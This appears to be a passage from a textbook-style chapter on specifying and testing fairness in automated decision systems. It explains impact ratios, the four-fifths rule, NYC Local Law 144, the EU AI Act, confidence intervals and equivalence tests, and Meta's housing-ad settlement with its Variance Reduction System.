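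In Kang's procedure, the team first writes the requirement, then lists what the software can sense and control, and writes down the assumptions. It then drafts a specification and checks whether the specification and the assumptions together guarantee the requirement. If they do not, the team starts again. A team that doubts an assumption can change the software, weaken the requirement or change the world outside the software. For example, the bank could require underwriters to give a written reason whenever they overturn a recommendation. It could also count overturned recommendations by group every month, since an assumption that held during the pilot may fail later.

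### Finding out what to require

Requirements engineers use the term "elicitation" for finding out what a system should do by asking the people it affects. For fairness, the chapter *Fairness* recommends starting with basic questions. Who benefits from the system, and who could it harm? What do different stakeholders expect, and where do they disagree? What does the law require, and what do activists say about this kind of product?

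Anti-discrimination law gives a first list of protected attributes, but it can miss some that matter. The chapter's examples are body height for a system that detects pedestrians and socioeconomic status for college admissions. People affected by a system can also point out problems its developers would not think of. Autistic customers, for instance, might report that figurative language in a mortgage form is hard to understand. To get this feedback before building a model, a team can show people a mock-up or have a person secretly play the model's part. If the team cannot reach the people affected, it can invent a typical user and ask what that user would do, though this depends on how much the team already knows about such users.

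For each fairness goal that applies, Microsoft's impact assessment template requires teams to name the stakeholders and list, in order of priority, any demographic groups that may need attention.

A team's make-up may affect which harms it notices. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) tested this with 27 pairs of software engineering students. In 13 pairs at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+, and in the other 14 both identified as heterosexual. Each pair spent about an hour ranking 24 user stories (short descriptions of features) for an invented loan approval system, scoring each from one to four. The researchers had labelled each story as fair, unfair or neutral but did not show the students the labels. They told the students to lower or remove the priority of any story that seemed discriminatory.

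Both sets of pairs generally favoured the fair features and rejected the unfair ones. The LGBTQ-diverse pairs rejected unfair features more consistently and made fewer mistakes about fairness. They also explained their choices more in terms of inclusion and ethical responsibility, while the other pairs gave more practical reasons.

The word "promotes" in the title is stronger than this design supports. The researchers chose to compare the pairs by sexual orientation only after the sessions, because it divided them into groups of similar size. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, and the students were volunteers who may have cared about fairness more than most. The experiment gives some reason to involve a wider range of people when writing requirements, but even a diverse team would still need to ask the applicants.

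### Separating values from measurement

Asking more people often reveals disagreement. *Fairness* reports a dispute that no measurement could have settled. Developers of an image search engine wanted more varied results for searches such as "CEO", but users regarded this as manipulation because they expected the results to reflect society as it is.

Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, describe how a team at Facebook, now Meta, tried to keep such questions apart from questions of fact. They consider fairness at three levels:

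- Product: are the product's goals fair, and how should it weigh the interests of different people?
- Policy: do the rules reflect those choices and take account of the people they affect?
- Implementation: do the models and human reviewers apply the rules as intended?

The levels also show who has to act. Engineers can fix a model that works badly for one group, but only the people in charge of policy can change a rule that is too narrow. If the product's goals are unfair, its leaders may have to rethink the whole product.

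The team's method has three steps. It lists the costs and benefits for each group, the people responsible decide which of them the system should give priority to, and analysts then measure whether it does so. Bakalar and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who must decide which patients should have chemotherapy. After consulting experts and others with a stake in the decision, the doctor judges that missing a cancer is four times as bad as treating someone who does not have it. If *c* is this cost ratio, the total cost is lowest when the doctor treats everyone whose chance of having cancer is above

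1/(1 + *c*).

With *c* = 4, the threshold is 20 per cent. It is the same for men and women as long as the errors are equally serious for both.

Equal thresholds can produce unequal error rates. In the paper's invented data, 26 per cent of the women and 22 per cent of the men have cancer, and the doctor misses 22 per cent of the cancers in women and 43 per cent of those in men. To narrow the gap, the doctor could also treat the 12 men in the next risk category, two of whom have cancer. This would avoid two missed cancers but give ten men chemotherapy they did not need. The doctor counts a missed cancer as four times as harmful as unnecessary chemotherapy, so by that standard the change would prevent 8 units of harm and add 10, leaving men as a group worse off.

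With chemotherapy, both kinds of error harm the patient, but a spam filter's errors harm different people. Wrongly removing a post harms its publisher, and missing a spam post harms readers. The formula does not determine how much worse one error is than the other, so the platform has to decide. If it decides that a wrongful removal is ten times as bad, *c* is 0.1 and the filter should remove a post only when it is at least 91 per cent likely to be spam.

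Analysts can also infer the relative weight given to different errors from the decision thresholds an existing system uses. Suppose doctors treat women whose cancer risk is at least 25 per cent and men whose risk is at least 16 per cent. They are acting as if a missed cancer were three times as bad as needless treatment for women and about five times as bad for men. If nobody intended this difference, it is a fault to correct.

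This method is useful, but it is not neutral. Minimising total cost is a value judgement, and someone who thinks men and women should have the same chance of a correct diagnosis may reject it. Bakalar and colleagues say that demanding equal error rates reflects a value judgement, and so does their alternative. Making a choice explicit also does not give everyone a say in it. *Fairness* points out that product owners usually have the power to put their own goals first.

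The mortgage requirement's 0.80 pass mark, 40 per cent limit and strict uncertainty rule are choices about values. The bank's leaders should make them, with advice from lawyers and applicants, and record their reasons. The analysts' job is to establish whether the ratio meets the rule. If they relax the uncertainty rule after a disappointing result, they are changing the bank's policy.

### Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

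Microsoft's 2022 Standard turned many of these ideas into instructions for product teams. Teams had to assess a system's likely impact early, usually while defining the product, and have reviewers approve the assessment before development began. They also had to update the assessment at least once a year.

Goal F1 of the Standard covers quality of service for different demographic groups, including groups defined by more than one characteristic. For each test, the team must state which components it will evaluate "in addition to the whole system". For each measure, it sets a maximum difference between groups and, where appropriate, a minimum level of performance for every group. Both limits are useful because a system can meet one and fail the other. A speech recogniser that gets 60 per cent of words right for every group has no gap but serves everyone badly. Another that gets 99 per cent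 right for one group and 85 per cent for another might meet a minimum of 80 per cent despite the large gap.

None of the nine requirements under F1 forbids releasing a system that misses its targets. After a miss, the team must reconsider the design, with a lawyer's advice on trade-offs, and document any factors that justify the remaining gap, such as background noise. It must also tell customers which groups the system may serve less well. Disclosure helps customers choose a product but does little for a person whose employer or bank has already bought it. A team that wants to use F1 as an acceptance criterion has to add its own rule for refusing release.

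Microsoft has since rebuilt the Standard, so its current wording may differ from F1. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the new version has separate requirements for models, platform services and applications, which also depend on whether Microsoft develops or deploys the component. Some core requirements always apply, and others apply only in particular scenarios. This structure fits the distinction between specifications and requirements. A team that supplies a model to many customers can specify how the model responds to given inputs, but only someone who knows the application can say what should happen to the people affected.

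### What organisations write in practice

Testable requirements seem to get less attention than the causes of unfairness in guidance published outside universities. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) examined blog posts, reports and technical articles that had not been peer reviewed. Four web searches in July 2025 returned 400 URLs. The researchers selected 103, analyzed 65 of those and extracted 686 relevant passages.

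| Subject of the passage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What a fairness requirement is | 78 | 11% |
| How teams manage such requirements | 202 | 29% |
| Why systems violate them | 231 | 34% |
| What happens when they do | 175 | 26% |

The definitions usually emphasised non-discrimination and equal treatment across groups, which is not much more specific than "treated fairly". Advice on managing requirements varied but focused on training models, reducing bias, handling data and monitoring. The causes of violations cited most often in the documents were unrepresentative data, model design, human judgement, and poor evaluation or transparency.

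Nguyen and colleagues define a fairness requirement as an explicit, verifiable statement that depends on its context. Much of the material they collected appears not to meet this definition. But they counted passages in documents that a search engine ranked highly, so their counts cannot show how many organisations write testable requirements for internal use.

Effort is one likely obstacle. Habibullah and colleagues showed their template to five practitioners, three of them from the car industry. All five thought the framework could be useful, but three found it difficult and time-consuming to fill in the template for every requirement. They suggested optional fields, default values and examples. A bank could reasonably write all eleven parts for loan offers and use shorter checks for intermediate scores.

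Ramadan and colleagues plan a database of fairness concepts and legal rules, linked so that a change in one can trigger updates to the requirements that depend on it. A tool called FairReq would use the database to help engineers fill in requirement templates, and another called FairCheck would check designs and finished systems against the completed requirements. The idea comes from security engineering, where similar databases have helped teams write and verify requirements. Security engineers can often agree on what counts as a vulnerability, but a bank would still have to decide which differences between applicants are unfair.

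## Choosing a measure and setting the pass mark

The bank in the mortgage example measured fairness by a ratio of offer rates and set its pass mark at 0.80, but it could have chosen a different measure or number. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, reviewed 95 studies and concluded that no definition of fairness suits every situation, so a team has to choose a measure that suits its application. Most of the work they reviewed came from universities and was not close to industrial use, so product teams have few tested examples to copy.

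### Matching the measure to the product

Selection rates suit products that allocate something scarce, such as jobs, loans or school places, because applicants care about the decision itself. *Fairness* calls monitoring these rates after release "straightforward and usually worthwhile".

Selection rates mislead when the pool of applicants changes. Suppose an employer hires 30 of 100 male applicants and 15 of 50 female applicants, or 30 per cent of each group. The next year it advertises widely to women, and 150 apply. It hires 30 of them, twice as many as before, and again hires 30 of 100 men. The women's selection rate falls to 20 per cent, and the impact ratio falls from 1.00 to 0.67. Conversely, an employer that discourages women from applying can improve its ratio if the women who still apply are the strongest candidates.

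Error rates suit products that flag people for investigation. A welfare office, for example, may be justified in flagging one group more often if fraud is more common in that group. The false positive rate measures how often the office flags innocent people in each group, and the false negative rate measures what share of fraud it misses.

Both rates depend on an accurate record of who committed fraud. Suppose the office flags 50 of 1,000 innocent people in each of two groups. Caseworkers clear all 50 in group A, but in group B they wrongly record 20 of the 50 as fraudsters. The records now show 980 innocent people in group B, 30 of whom were flagged. Group B's false positive rate is therefore 3.1 per cent, against 5 per cent for group A, so the group that the office treated worse appears to have been treated better.

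Speech or face recognition can serve one person well without taking anything from anyone else, so the appropriate measure is the gap in quality between groups, such as the difference in the share of words transcribed correctly. A developer can close this gap by deliberately making the product worse for the group it serves best, a technique *Fairness* mentions. Setting a minimum level of quality for every group, as Microsoft's Standard does, limits how much worse the developer can make it.

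A quality gap can also disappear from the data when dissatisfied users leave. Suppose a voice assistant gets 95 per cent of words right for everyone in group A. In group B it gets 95 per cent right for 600 people and 70 per cent right for 400 others, an average of 85 per cent. If those 400 stop using it, accuracy calculated from later usage logs will be 95 per cent for both groups.

Rankings need a measure of exposure, meaning the attention a group can expect from its positions in a list. *Fairness* describes a Google photo search for "CEO" whose first result was a woman. Other women appeared near the top, but users had to go to page two to find a Black CEO. Counting everyone in the results would miss this difference in position.

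To calculate exposure, a tester gives each position a weight. A common choice for position *k* is 1/log₂(*k* + 1), which gives a weight of 1 to first place, 0.63 to second and 0.29 to tenth. Suppose a recruiter sees ten candidates, with group A in the top five places and group B in the bottom five. Each group makes up half the list, but group B gets only 54% as much exposure as group A.

The result depends on an assumption about how people read lists. With weights of 1/*k*, which fall faster, group B's exposure is 0.28 times group A's. If the recruiter reads all ten applications with equal care, the order may not matter. A team should therefore base the weights on what its users actually look at.

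Many products do more than one of these things. The hiring product, for example, both ranks and selects people. Its acceptance criterion should use the selection rate for hiring, because being hired is the main outcome. Exposure in the recruiter's list can help explain a gap in that rate.

### The four-fifths rule and its critics

The best-known pass mark for selection rates is 0.8. Under the Uniform Guidelines, US enforcement agencies generally regard an impact ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. The text of the rule, as published by the EEOC (2024), allows exceptions in both directions:

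- A ratio above 0.8 may still indicate adverse impact if the difference is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying.
- A ratio below 0.8 may not indicate adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting made the pool of applicants untypical. The employer that advertised to women could use this exception.

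If the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period or at the same procedure's results elsewhere. As in *Teal*, an employer can still justify a procedure that has an adverse impact. The rule therefore helps agencies decide which cases need a closer look, and was not designed to certify that a system is fair.

*The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) describes the rule as intuitively appealing and simple to calculate, but also identifies many ambiguities in how it is defined and used. The calculation itself can give odd results. Suppose a background check clears 98 per cent of group A and 90 per cent of group B. The ratio is 0.92, well above the pass mark of 0.8, but people in group B fail the check five times as often. At low selection rates, the rule can seem too strict. If an employer hires 2 per cent of one group and 1.5 per cent of another,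 the ratio is 0.75, below the pass mark, although the gap is only half a percentage point.

The EEOC may soon drop the rule from its policy. The proposal to rescind the Guidelines has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that, by the commission's own summary, this would not affect how other agencies apply them. Employers also have reasons to keep monitoring their selection tools. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warned that the Justice Department's opinion "isn't a free pass to cease statistical monitoring."

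### Pass marks based on the old process or on harm

An owner can also require a new system to be at least as fair as the process it replaces. Suppose the bank's underwriters, working without a model, produce an impact ratio of 0.70, and the new system produces 0.76. The new system fails the four-fifths rule, but rejecting it would leave applicants with a less equal process. The bank could reasonably release it and set a deadline for reaching 0.80.

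The ratio can improve while the disadvantaged group becomes worse off. If the underwriters approved 60 per cent of group A and 42 per cent of group B, and the new system approves 40 and 32 per cent, the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.80, but group B gets fewer loans than before. The bank should compare the approval rates as well as the ratio, and run both processes on the same applications so that a change in applicants does not distort the result.

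A third approach is to derive the pass mark from the harm a gap would cause. Suppose a benefits office checks 100,000 innocent claimants from each of two groups every year. If the false positive rates differ by one percentage point, the office flags 1,000 more innocent people in one group than in the other. It might accept this if a flag leads only to a phone call, but if a flag stops someone's payments for a month, it might tolerate no more than 50 extra cases, or a gap of 0.05 percentage points.

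This approach makes the owner say what a gap would do to people, but a limit on the number of people does little to protect small groups. Fifty extra cases among 1,000 claimants would be a gap of five percentage points. The office therefore needs a limit on the rate as well.

Negotiation can also produce a pass mark, as it did for Meta's housing ads.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers in New York City to measure the impact of automated hiring tools but sets no pass mark. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

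The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), issued by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), sets out the calculations. For a tool that selects people, the auditor computes selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that scores people, the auditor computes the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample, then compares those shares.

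The median can be a poor substitute for the threshold an employer uses. In the earlier example of a screening model, slightly under half of applicants scored above 60, so the median was just below 60. An audit based on the median would give a ratio of about 0.90 and miss the ratio of 0.60 for an employer whose threshold is 80.

The required audit checks only one component of the hiring process. In one of DCWP's examples, an employer needs an audit of a tool that only screens CVs at an early stage, and the audit does not cover who gets the job. Employers can also pool their data, and according to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law*, the city does not require the data to concern the same type of job. An employer could therefore rely on an audit that mostly reflects other companies' jobs and settings, although it must contribute its own data if it has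 already used the tool.

The rule also leaves out some tools that influence hiring. It applies when an employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a score the same weight as an interview may not need an audit.

DCWP tells employers that Local Law 144 "does not require any specific actions based on the results" of an audit. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without violating that law, although other discrimination laws still apply. Publication may embarrass an employer into making changes, but an acceptance criterion also needs a consequence for failure.

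The city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, but the state comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller criticised how the city handled complaints and found that its reviews of employers' compliance were inaccurate.

The city takes the race and sex categories for the audits from the EEO-1, a federal workforce report that the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing in July. If the report is abolished, the city can keep the same groups, but it may have to define them itself.

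### The EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to set their pass marks in advance. They must test "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. They can test at any point during development, but must test before the system goes on the market or into service. The tests may include trials in real-world conditions.

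Fixing the threshold in advance prevents a developer from choosing one that the results already meet. But the article does not set a measure or a maximum acceptable gap. A provider could satisfy its wording with a weak threshold unless somebody successfully argued that the threshold was not appropriate to the system's purpose. Because the test comes before a sale, it cannot cover every cut-off score that customers might later choose.

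These duties do not yet apply to most of the products discussed here. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the start date for high-risk systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

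The Act also addresses the legal obstacle to collecting sensitive data for bias audits. *Article 4a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data "exceptionally", where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider testing for ethnic bias may therefore be able to use ethnicity data, but it must justify doing so.

### How many people a test needs

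A sample can produce a ratio above the pass mark by luck, so a test has to include enough people to make this unlikely. Suppose a system selects 50 per cent of group A and 42 per cent of group B. The impact ratio is 0.84. A standard way to find its 95 per cent confidence interval is to work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

SE = √[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group. With 100 people per group, SE is 0.154. The interval runs from 0.84 ÷ e^(1.96 × 0.154) to 0.84 × e^(1.96 × 0.154), or from 0.62 to 1.14. The same rates in larger samples give narrower intervals.

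| People per group | 95% interval for the ratio | Rules out equal rates (a ratio of 1)? | Rules out a ratio below 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62 to 1.14 | No | No |
| 2,000 | 0.79 to 0.90 | Yes | No |
| 5,000 | 0.80 to 0.88 | Yes | Yes |

The lower end of the last interval is 0.805 before rounding, just above the pass mark. At these rates, about 3,850 people per group would have been enough.

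A team planning a test needs more people than that, because the sample may come out worse than the true rates. If the true ratio is 0.84, a test with 3,850 people per group has only about an even chance of ruling out a ratio below 0.8. With 5,000 per group the chance is about 60 per cent, and an 80 per cent chance takes roughly 7,900. If the true ratio were 0.95, the team would need far fewer people, because the result would usually be well above the pass mark.

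### "No significant difference" and equivalence tests

Teams often report that they found no statistically significant difference between groups, which readers may mistake for proof that the groups fared equally. A significance test starts from the assumption that the groups have equal rates and rejects it only on strong evidence, which a small sample rarely provides. The UK laboratory that tested police facial search also used statistical significance in judging whether the system was equitable.

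With 100 people per group, the gap between 50 and 42 per cent is not significant. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in four. But if the true rates really were 50 and 42 per cent, a test with this many people would miss the difference about four times in five. Even with true rates of 50 and 35 per cent, a ratio of 0.70, it would miss the difference about four times in ten.

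With large samples, by contrast, even a small difference can be statistically significant. With 5,000 people per group, the difference between 50 and 48 per cent is just significant, although the ratio is 0.96. A pass mark of "no significant difference" would reject this system and accept the one with a ratio of 0.84 and 100 people per group. It would also give owners a reason to test as few people as possible.

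An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the gap is too large, and the system passes only if the data rule this out. If R is the true ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's, the two tests start from different assumptions:

- Significance test: R = 1.
- Equivalence test with a margin of four-fifths: R ≤ 0.8 or R ≥ 1.25.

The upper limit of 1.25 is 1/0.8 and protects group A in the same way. A sample passes only if its whole confidence interval lies between the two limits. Of the three samples in the table, only the one with 5,000 people per group passes. The strict rule in the mortgage requirement also applies to the whole interval, which must be above 0.80 when each group is compared with the most favoured one.

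An equivalence test is a better acceptance test because a lack of evidence no longer counts in the system's favour, but a small organisation may never collect enough data to pass. An employer that receives 200 applications a year could combine several years' results or use evidence from other employers with the same tool, as the Uniform Guidelines allow when numbers are small. However, the system may change over several years, and other employers may use different settings and recruiters.

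Local Law 144 leaves open how much data a bias audit needs. The rule allows an employer to use test data if it lacks enough historical data for "a statistically significant bias audit". This phrase is confusing because statistical significance applies to a difference between groups, not to an audit. Crowell & Moring report that the city has set no specific requirement for significance and lets employers rely on the auditor's judgement about whether they have enough data.

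### Many groups and their intersections

A system can treat women and men equally overall, and all ethnic groups equally overall, but still treat women from one ethnic group badly. Testers therefore also compare intersections, which are groups defined by more than one attribute. Each added attribute splits the sample into smaller groups.

A sample table in DCWP's rule shows how quickly groups shrink when sex and ethnicity are combined. Among its 2,571 invented applicants, every ratio by sex or ethnicity alone is at least 0.84. Combining the two produces 14 groups, and the lowest ratio, 0.789, is for Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in that group, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The 95 per cent interval for the 0.789 ratio runs from about 0.44 to 1.40, so the result is compatible with both severe disadvantage and a large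 advantage.

Another table in the rule includes groups of only four people. JD Supra's *Summarizing the Updated Final Rules* advises caution with ratios from such small samples. The rule lets auditors leave out the impact ratio for any group making up less than 2 per cent of the data, but they must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate. The 17 women make up 0.7 per cent. To get 5,000 applicants from a group of that share, an employer would need about 756,000 applications in all.

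*Fairness* gives the example of Sikhs, who make up less than 0.2 per cent of the US population, so a random sample of 10,000 people would include fewer than 20 on average. In some tests, the team can get a larger sample by choosing whom to include. A team testing speech recognition can recruit more Sikh speakers, but a bank that wants to know its real approval rates has to wait for people to apply.

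Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. Suppose a tester compares 13 groups with a fourteenth and treats a difference as real if it would occur by chance only 5 per cent of the time. If all the groups have the same true rate and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹³ = 49 per cent.

The comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same reference group, but the calculation shows the scale of the problem. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons, so a difference counts only if the probability of one at least that large arising by chance is below about 0.4 per cent. This prevents most false alarms but makes real disadvantages harder to detect, especially in small groups.

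Impact ratios can also mislead because they compare each group with whichever has the highest rate, and chance can inflate that rate. Suppose 14 groups of 100 people all have a true selection rate of 50 per cent. By chance alone, the highest observed rate would typically be about 58.5 per cent and the lowest about 41.5 per cent. The ratio between them is 0.71, so an equal system would usually fail the four-fifths rule. With 2,000 people in each group, the lowest ratio would typically be 0.93. Choosing a fixed reference group before the test avoids comparing every group with the one whose rate happened to be highest.

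A strict equivalence rule does not need a correction for false passes if every group has to pass. A system that disadvantages one group would have to pass that group's comparison by chance, however many other groups there are. But a fair system has many chances to fail. If it has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of 13 independent comparisons, it has only a 25 per cent chance of passing them all.

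The mortgage requirement has this weakness because it applies the strict rule to every combination of race and sex. Suppose the bank's pilot had groups the same sizes as those in DCWP's table and made offers to about half the applicants in each. The interval for the group of 17 would still start at about 0.62, and the bank would have to reject a system with equal outcomes.

The bank could fix this by deciding before the pilot which groups are large enough for the strict rule. For the smaller groups, it could have a second underwriter review every refusal, and it could keep adding new applications after release until it has enough for a test. It should also set a deadline for that test, or it might never test the smallest groups.

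## A numerical target in practice: Meta's housing ads

In January 2023, Meta and the US Justice Department agreed on numerical fairness targets for housing ads on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. The targets applied to who saw the ads, so they covered the combined effect of Meta's models and the auction that places each ad. Meta had to report its results every four months, and an outside reviewer checked them.

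### The settlement

The Fair Housing Act forbids housing discrimination, including in ads, based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin. In March 2019, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Meta, then called Facebook, with violating the Act. The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 and filed a settlement the same day. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, this was the United States' first case challenging algorithmic bias under the Act.

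The U.S. Department of Justice's complaint concerned three parts of Meta's advertising system. Advertisers could include or exclude users by protected characteristics, a "lookalike" tool found users who resembled an advertiser's existing audience, and Meta's algorithms decided which of the targeted users received an ad. The complaint alleged that Meta had discriminated intentionally by designing algorithms that relied on protected characteristics, and it also alleged disparate impact.

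In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing but agreed to withdraw the lookalike tool for housing ads and to keep its existing limits on targeting. It also agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to bring the audience that saw each housing ad closer to the audience eligible to see it. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which the Department describes on its page about the case as the most it could seek under the Act at the time.

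### How an ad's audience becomes skewed

An advertiser first chooses targeting criteria, such as people who live near a certain city. Its budget rarely covers everyone who meets them, so Meta's software decides which of these people see the ad. Each time a user could be shown an ad, the software runs an auction among the ads that target that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

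Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking the ad. Meta usually sets the bid as well, within the advertiser's budget.

Suppose an ad for a flat has a bid of $2 and a quality score of 0.01, and the strongest rival ad has a total value of 0.06 for every user. The model predicts a 3 per cent chance of a click from each woman and a 2 per cent chance from each man. The ad's total value is then 0.07 for women and 0.05 for men, so it wins only the auctions for women. Men never see the ad, although the advertiser targeted both sexes and the model rated men two-thirds as likely as women to click.

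Rival ads can have the same effect. If other advertisers bid more to reach women, the ad for the flat may reach mostly men even when the model predicts equal interest. Checking each advertiser's bids separately would not reveal this. Dwork and Ilvento proved in 2019 that fair components can combine into an unfair system.

### Eligible ratio, delivery ratio and variance

The settlement measures skew in impressions. An impression is one display of an ad to one user, so a person who sees the same ad five times accounts for five impressions.

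The eligible audience consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting criteria and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. A group's **eligible ratio** is its share of the impressions this audience received from all advertisers in those 30 days, so people who see more ads count for more. If an eligible audience has 600 women who each saw 100 ads and 400 men who each saw 150, both groups received 60,000 impressions, and the eligible ratio is 50/50 even though 60 per cent of the people are women.

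A group's **delivery ratio** is its share of the impressions of the ad being tested. The **variance** is half the sum of the differences between the two ratios:

Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|,

where the sum runs over the groups. (This differs from the usual statistical meaning of the word.) Meta calculates it once for men and women and once for four racial groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from their surnames and postcodes.

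Suppose men receive 40 per cent of an ad's impressions and women 60 per cent, while the eligible ratio is 50/50. The variance is

½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10 per cent.

In other words, Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to match the eligible ratio.

A group can be at a large disadvantage even when the variance is 10 per cent. In this example, men receive impressions at 0.67 times the women's rate, relative to their eligible shares, which would fall short of the four-fifths rule. The disadvantage can be larger for a small group. If a group with an eligible ratio of 10 per cent never sees the ad, the variance can still be only 10 per cent, because the group's share of impressions, which went to other people, is only a tenth of the total.

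The baseline also does not account for bias in the targeting itself. If an advertiser uploads a list of customers who are nearly all white, the eligible audience is nearly all white, and an ad shown in the same proportions has a variance of zero. The settlement dealt with targeting separately by restricting the options advertisers could use.

### The coverage targets

The agreement does not limit the variance of every ad. It sets targets for coverage, which is the share of housing ads whose variance is within a given limit. A joint letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) raised these targets in three stages during 2023. The final ones applied from the end of that year:

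| Variance | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with more than 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| By sex, at most 10% | 90.2% of ads | 91.7% of ads |
| By sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| By estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| By estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

For example, variance by sex had to be at most 10 per cent for 91.7 per cent of the ads with more than 1,000 impressions. The remaining 8.3 per cent could have any variance.

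Meta and the Justice Department chose these figures after the settlement. While Meta was developing the VRS, the two sides met every month to discuss its test results and possible targets. Targets as precise as 91.7 per cent seem to have been based on what the system could achieve rather than on how much skew is acceptable to people looking for a home. That may have been the only basis on which both sides would agree.

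The agreement set no automatic penalty for missing the targets. If the reviewer could not verify that Meta had met them, Meta had to explain the likely cause and what it would do about it. After two failures in a row, either side could start a dispute procedure, which required at least 60 days of talks before a judge could step in. A failing system could therefore have run for about ten months before the case reached court.

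### Adjusting bids without changing the models

The VRS starts after an ad has had some impressions. It compares the ad's delivery ratio with its eligible ratio, then raises or lowers the bid for particular users to bring the two closer together. It repeats the measurement throughout the campaign.

In the example of the flat, the VRS could multiply the bid for a man by 1.3. This would raise the ad's total value for him from 0.05 to 0.062, enough to beat the rival ad. The VRS could also multiply the bid for a woman by 0.8. This would lower the total value for her from 0.07 to 0.058, and she would no longer see the ad. The click model would still predict a 3 per cent chance of a click for her and 2 per cent for him. A component-level check of that model would therefore find the same gap with or without the VRS, even though the ad's audience had changed.

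The VRS is itself a learned component. It takes the latest measurement of the ad's variance and a list of numbers that summarises the user, and predicts whether a higher or lower bid will reduce the variance. It does not receive the user's race or sex, but the summary must contain some information related to them, or the adjustments could not shift impressions between groups.

This approach can correct skew whatever its cause, including competition from other advertisers. It also acts with a delay, since the VRS must measure an imbalance before correcting it.

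### What the reviewer checked

Meta proposed Guidehouse, a consulting firm, as the independent reviewer and paid its fees, and the Justice Department consented. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) covers January to April 2023 and describes a two-step check. The firm first created data about invented users and ads, processed it independently, and compared its results with Meta's. It then used Meta's impression counts for each real housing ad to recalculate the variance and work out how many ads were within the limits.

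Meta met every target in the first period. Its vice president for civil rights, Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, reported that the second review also found Meta in compliance. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) then covered the first period under the final targets, and two further reviews followed that year. These are the results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, with the targets in brackets:

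| Period | Sex, variance at most 10% | Race, variance at most 10% | Race, variance at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2023 | 89.7% (82.6%) | 77.2% (72.2%) | 56.7% (54.3%) |
| September–December 2023 | 94.8% (91.7%) | 82.3% (81.0%) | 63.4% (61.0%) |
| January–April 2024 | 95.5% (91.7%) | 82.9% (81.0%) | 64.3% (61.0%) |
| May–August 2024 | 95.1% (91.7%) | 85.5% (81.0%) | 68.8% (61.0%) |

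The reviews found some faults. Because of a software problem at the end of 2023, some of the samples Meta used to estimate eligible audiences were smaller than intended. Guidehouse reported that, in early 2024, Meta's calculation left out some ads that advertisers had labelled as both housing and another category, such as credit. The firm estimated the effect of each fault and concluded that Meta would have met the targets anyway.

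Guidehouse also tested how much the results depended on Meta's methods. Meta adds random noise to its counts by race to protect users' privacy. On the invented data, this noise reduced the share of ads with a variance of at most 5 per cent from 54.2 to 32.9 per cent, which made the system look worse than it was. By the fifth review, Guidehouse had identified conditions in which noise could make the results look better, but it judged that they did not affect its verdict.

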